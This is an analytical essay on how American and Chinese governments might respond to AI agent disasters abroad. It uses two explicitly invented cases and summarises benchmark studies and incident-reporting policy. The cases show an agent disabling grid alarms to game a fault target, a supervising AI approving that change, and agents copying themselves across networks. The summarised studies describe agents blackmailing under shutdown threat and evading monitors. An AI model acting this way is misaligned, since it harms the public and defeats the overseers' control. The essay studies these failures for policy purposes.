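Suppose an American electricity company uses an AI agent built on a closed American model to maintain its control software. The company tells the agent to keep the number of reported faults below a target. During a heat wave, the agent meets the target by switching off the temperature alarms on overloaded transformers. The transformers burn out, two million people lose power for four days, and 90 of them die from the heat.

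Investigators publish the logs and identify three causes. The developer had trained the agent in environments that rewarded it for passing automated checks, and the agent had learned to tamper with the checks. Against the developer's advice, the electricity company had given the agent permission to change alarms. A second AI system that was supposed to supervise the agent approved its change to the alarms as routine maintenance.

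A Chinese official would probably say that American companies are racing to sell closed systems that nobody else can inspect, and that in China a model has to pass the government's tests before the public can use it.

China does regulate AI differently. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI, but not in the way US*, writes that most new public-facing models in China must be registered and pass a battery of tests. But the rules he describes generally concern political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders and chatbots that harm children. A model could pass every test of what it says about political topics such as Taiwan and still do something dangerous, such as switching off an alarm.

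Closed weights did not cause the blackout, since an open-weight model with the same training would also have caused it. The lack of Chinese testing contributed only if Chinese tests would have caught the tampering. Chinese officials could also blame the electricity company for ignoring the developer's advice. They would be using the American developer's compliance defense, much as a British minister used the Soviet one in 1986. They would then need to show that Chinese electricity companies follow such advice.

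Engineers could settle much of this by building a simulated grid with the same fault target, alarms and permissions, and running Chinese agents on it thousands of times. If the agents left the alarms alone even when they could not meet the target honestly, and engineers could tell why from their training records, the official would have a good case. If even one agent switched the alarms off, he could no longer say that Chinese models do not behave that way. He might still have a defense if Chinese law banned agents from controlling safety alarms and inspectors had confirmed that companies obeyed. That defense would be much weaker if even one Chinese electricity company was found to have given an agent the same permission.

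### An invented Chinese disaster

Suppose a Chinese port uses AI agents built on a Chinese open-weight model to run its cranes and handle its paperwork. The port has trained the model further on its own data, which weakened the safeguards. After a power failure, the agents try to restore service by copying themselves onto any computer they can reach, including some abroad. The copies overload hospital networks in four countries, and 140 patients die before engineers remove the last copy three weeks later.

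The investigators find that the port's extra training had removed the model's usual refusal to enter other people's systems. The developer had never tested whether the model would copy itself. Nobody could switch off all the copies at once, because each ran with no connection to the developer.

An American official would probably say that Chinese companies release powerful models with weak guardrails and can't recall them, while American companies run theirs on their own servers, where they can monitor them and turn them off.

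This is a better defense than the Chinese official's. If the agents had needed the developer's servers to run, the developer could have cut them off within minutes or hours. The length of the outbreak, and probably most of the deaths, therefore depended on the model being open. But the initial intrusion didn't require an open model, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without open weights.

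But the claimed difference exists only for some American models. Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models too, and American companies run Chinese ones. A closed model could also cause an outbreak that nobody can switch off if a person or an AI copied its weights without authorization, because the developer would have no control over the copy. Delaney and colleagues include such copying among the harms they want developers to report on.

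The official could support his claim with a drill in which an American developer tried to stop every customer's agents at once and published how long it took. He would also need an inventory of the models that American ports, hospitals and power companies run, including the permissions each model has. If the Chinese model turned up in an American port, his claim would fail whether or not the two countries' technologies were similar. If Congress then banned that model, he would have to show that the port's replacement was easier to stop.

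### Trying the failure at home

A government that hears about an AI disaster abroad can put its own country's models into a simulation of the same situation and watch what they do. If the model that failed has open weights, the government can run that exact model too. After Chernobyl, no Western government could reproduce the explosion in a real RBMK reactor, so engineers had to rely on calculations, which they argued about for years.

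This need not cost much. For *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), university researchers in Toronto and elsewhere tested ten models through a commercial service that sells access to them. They wrote 35 scenarios set in ordinary workplaces such as banks, hospitals and law firms. The agent had a few routine tasks, and while reading its email it might learn that the company was about to shut it down or take away its tools. It also came across an opportunity to respond in a harmful way. The researchers ran each scenario 25 times per model, for a total of 875 runs per model, and had another AI judge whether the agent had misbehaved.

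The agents misbehaved in 0.2 percent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 62.1 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers removed both the threat and the opportunity, no model exceeded 1.3 percent. The only Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, misbehaved in 33.1 percent of runs, which was worse than the models from OpenAI and Anthropic but better than those from Google and Elon Musk's xAI. One fairly old model cannot represent China, but the developers' nationalities were a poor guide to how the models behaved in this test.

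*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared ten Chinese models with three American ones. The researchers scored each model on whether it pursued aims its users did not intend, whether it was capable of causing harm, and whether it could evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, reasoning that loss of control requires all three. As an invented example, a model that scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.04 overall. If its score for evading monitoring were 0.5 instead of 0.1, it would get 0.20.

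To test whether the combined score predicted failures, they ran 400 simulated cases in which an agent could pursue a harmful aim. A case counted as a failure only if the agent succeeded and another AI monitoring it did not notice. The correlation between the models' scores and their failure rates was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. That figure is uncertain because there were so few models, and the simulations share much of their design with the tests that produced the scores. Still, two American models of similar capability behaved quite differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had comparatively low failure rates, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, apparently because it was better at evading the monitor.

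Other work has similar findings. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail when it was the most direct way to keep pursuing their assigned goal. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) found misbehavior common in mainstream models, although different model families could respond to the same pair of situations in opposite ways.

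The same kinds of failure recur across developers and countries, but how often they occur varies so much between models that no single failure rate describes "American AI" or "Chinese AI". In AM-Bench, Anthropic's rate fell from 7 percent to 0.2 percent between two successive models, while OpenAI's ranged from 4.2 to 18.5 percent depending on the model. A developer may therefore be right that its model is safer than the one that failed, but the same might not be true of its next version or a cheaper one.

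### When nothing happens in the test

A government that tries to reproduce a foreign failure and finds that its own models behave well should be cautious about announcing that they are safe, because the failure may be rare. Suppose an agent switches off an alarm once in every 1,000 runs. The chance that 25 test runs all go well is 0.999 to the power of 25, or about 97.5 percent. If companies use the agent for 100,000 such tasks a day, they can expect about 100 daily failures. The government would need about 3,000 clean runs to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, and that holds only if the test resembles real use.

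Engineers who test their own model by copying a foreign accident exactly could miss its weakness, because a model that would never disable an alarm to meet a target might do so to avoid being shut down. A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is in a test. Zhang and colleagues hid threats in emails and documents partly to prevent this, and Huang and colleagues count the ability to recognize such situations as one of the dangers they measure. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, warns that benchmark scores do not reliably predict how models behave in deployment.

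A failure in a test can mislead too, because the scenario may be contrived or the judge may be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues checked their AI judge against a human expert, it had often mistaken neutral phrases for malicious ones. But if engineers have copied the foreign situation faithfully and checked the logs themselves, one failure refutes the claim that the domestic model would never fail that way. Passing every test can only set an upper limit on how often it would. A government that wants reassurance therefore has to test much more thoroughly than one that wants a warning, though it has less reason to test thoroughly.

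### Would a disaster change policy?

Kyle Chan thinks cooperation will be impossible until Americans understand that China has its own worries about AI. He writes that Chinese policymakers worry more about threats to political and social stability than about AI escaping human control, and that Chinese companies believe rapid AI self-improvement is a long way off. But he sees limited signs of change. A senior official at China's internet regulator has cited the American break-ins in a warning about "extreme loss of control". If the two countries do cooperate, Chan expects them to do so out of national interest. On this view, an American disaster would influence Chinese policy most if it exposed a danger to something the government already wanted to protect, such as the power grid or public order.

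Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, is more pessimistic. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote an article that warned AI could threaten the Party's hold on power and named two American models. According to 世界新聞網, Gao took the article to mean that Beijing regards AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather than a problem all countries share.

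Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment expects the United States and China to interpret the same incident differently. He told Thompson that Americans ask whether each safety incident means human-level AI is close, while China's leaders assess new evidence without that conclusion in mind. China's leaders could be slower to take alarm because they have no prior story about runaway machines, or more willing to because they have not spent years arguing that such alarm is foolish.

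On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published an opinion article headlined "China's A.I. Freak out Is Coming. Just Wait." According to Global Times, the article predicted that China would also panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies, so Americans who fear that a slowdown would give China the lead should be patient. Global Times called the article closer to fiction than analysis and said there was no freak-out "now or on the horizon", because China was developing AI under careful guidance and with robust safety measures.

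The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because a government can clamp down on companies without panicking. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes something like this already happening in China. Officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. The technology company Tencent published an 81-page safety report that included outside evaluations, and DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether one of its models could escape human control. Such reports were previously rare. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, which found that developers provided a safety report for only 3.6 percent of them. She doubts that the new efforts will be enough, but thinks a party so concerned with control has little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked.

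None of these forecasts has been properly tested. An accident inside China would probably matter more there than a larger one abroad. Thorbecke argued in an earlier column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, that worrying behavior by Chinese agents is probably only a matter of time. Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents, and the country has nearly 1,000 competing large language models. The first serious Chinese accident would also show whether American officials treat it as a warning about agents or about China.

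### Blaming a rival and tightening one's own rules

A government can blame a rival and still tighten its own rules. Chen Yixin presented American models as a threat, but according to Chan, his warning also showed that Beijing was speeding up its response and trying to use AI to fix its own weaknesses. Similarly, after Chernobyl the American nuclear regulator called the Soviet reactor irrelevant to its existing rules, but then used the accident to check those rules.

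The United States might blame China while also tightening the rules on its own AI companies. Chinese analysts expect that if American politicians slow down their own AI companies, they will impose a matching slowdown on China's by cutting off its chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*. Otherwise their opponents would accuse them of handing China a victory. An American government that wanted stricter rules at home might therefore talk more about Chinese recklessness, to justify the restrictions on China that made the domestic rules politically possible.

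A rival's recklessness does not automatically justify carrying on. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers depend so much on following American ones that the United States could slow down considerably and keep much of its lead. If that is right, American officials who say they would regulate if China did are overstating their dilemma. The estimate is uncertain, and it would weaken if Chinese companies became more self-reliant.

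The larger risk is that blaming a rival leads a country to regulate the wrong thing. After the invented outbreak, Congress might ban Chinese models but leave American agents with the same access to hospital networks. After the invented blackout, Beijing might keep American agents off its grid but let Chinese ones change the alarms. Either ban could be sensible, but it would not address the risk from domestic agents. Whether a country's new rules would have stopped the same sequence of events at home is a better test of whether it has learned from a disaster than whom its officials blamed.

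### Reports, investigations and common tests

Some developers already have to report incidents. A California law, SB 53, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Delaney and colleagues. The European Union's code of practice sets its signatories deadlines of 2 to 15 days. These reports go to the authorities at home, and a foreign government would need more than notice of an incident to apply the three-part test. It would have to know which model failed, what instructions and permissions it had, how its developer had trained it, and why the monitoring missed the failure.

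Companies would object to sharing some of this information with a rival, both to protect their secrets and because a detailed account of a successful attack can help the next attacker. Delaney and colleagues propose a partial solution for reports on internal risks, in which developers describe AI misbehavior in public and put details that would help a malicious insider in a confidential annex. Incident reports could do the same, but the public part would at least need to describe the situation well enough for others to simulate it.

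A joint investigation would go further. In aviation, the country that built an aircraft has a right to take part in investigating a crash abroad, but that works because governments agreed to the rules long before most of the crashes. It is hard to imagine Washington letting Chinese engineers read an American power company's logs a week after a blackout, or Beijing agreeing to the reverse. Chinese experts quoted by Hindustan Times suspect the two countries distrust each other too much to agree even on new shared principles. Independent investigators whom both sides accept would be more realistic. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face break-in, and Tencent and DeepSeek have now paid outsiders to test their models, so companies in both countries have some experience with outside scrutiny.

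Common tests are the easiest of the three to start, since researchers already run them without a treaty. The Tsinghua team tested American models and had a co-author at Cambridge, and AM-Bench included a Chinese model. Governments could add scenarios based on real incidents and publish every major model's results. But developers will train their models to pass any test whose contents they know, so some scenarios would have to stay secret and change often, and rivals would have to trust whoever kept them secret.

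Developers could state in their regular safety reports what they rely on to prevent each kind of disaster. They might say, for example, that an agent cannot change safety alarms, or that they can shut down every copy of it within an hour. This would not require cooperation between governments. If an agent abroad then caused a disaster, the public could check whether the foreign developer had relied on the same protection. The reports would also make it much harder to claim afterwards that some other difference was decisive.
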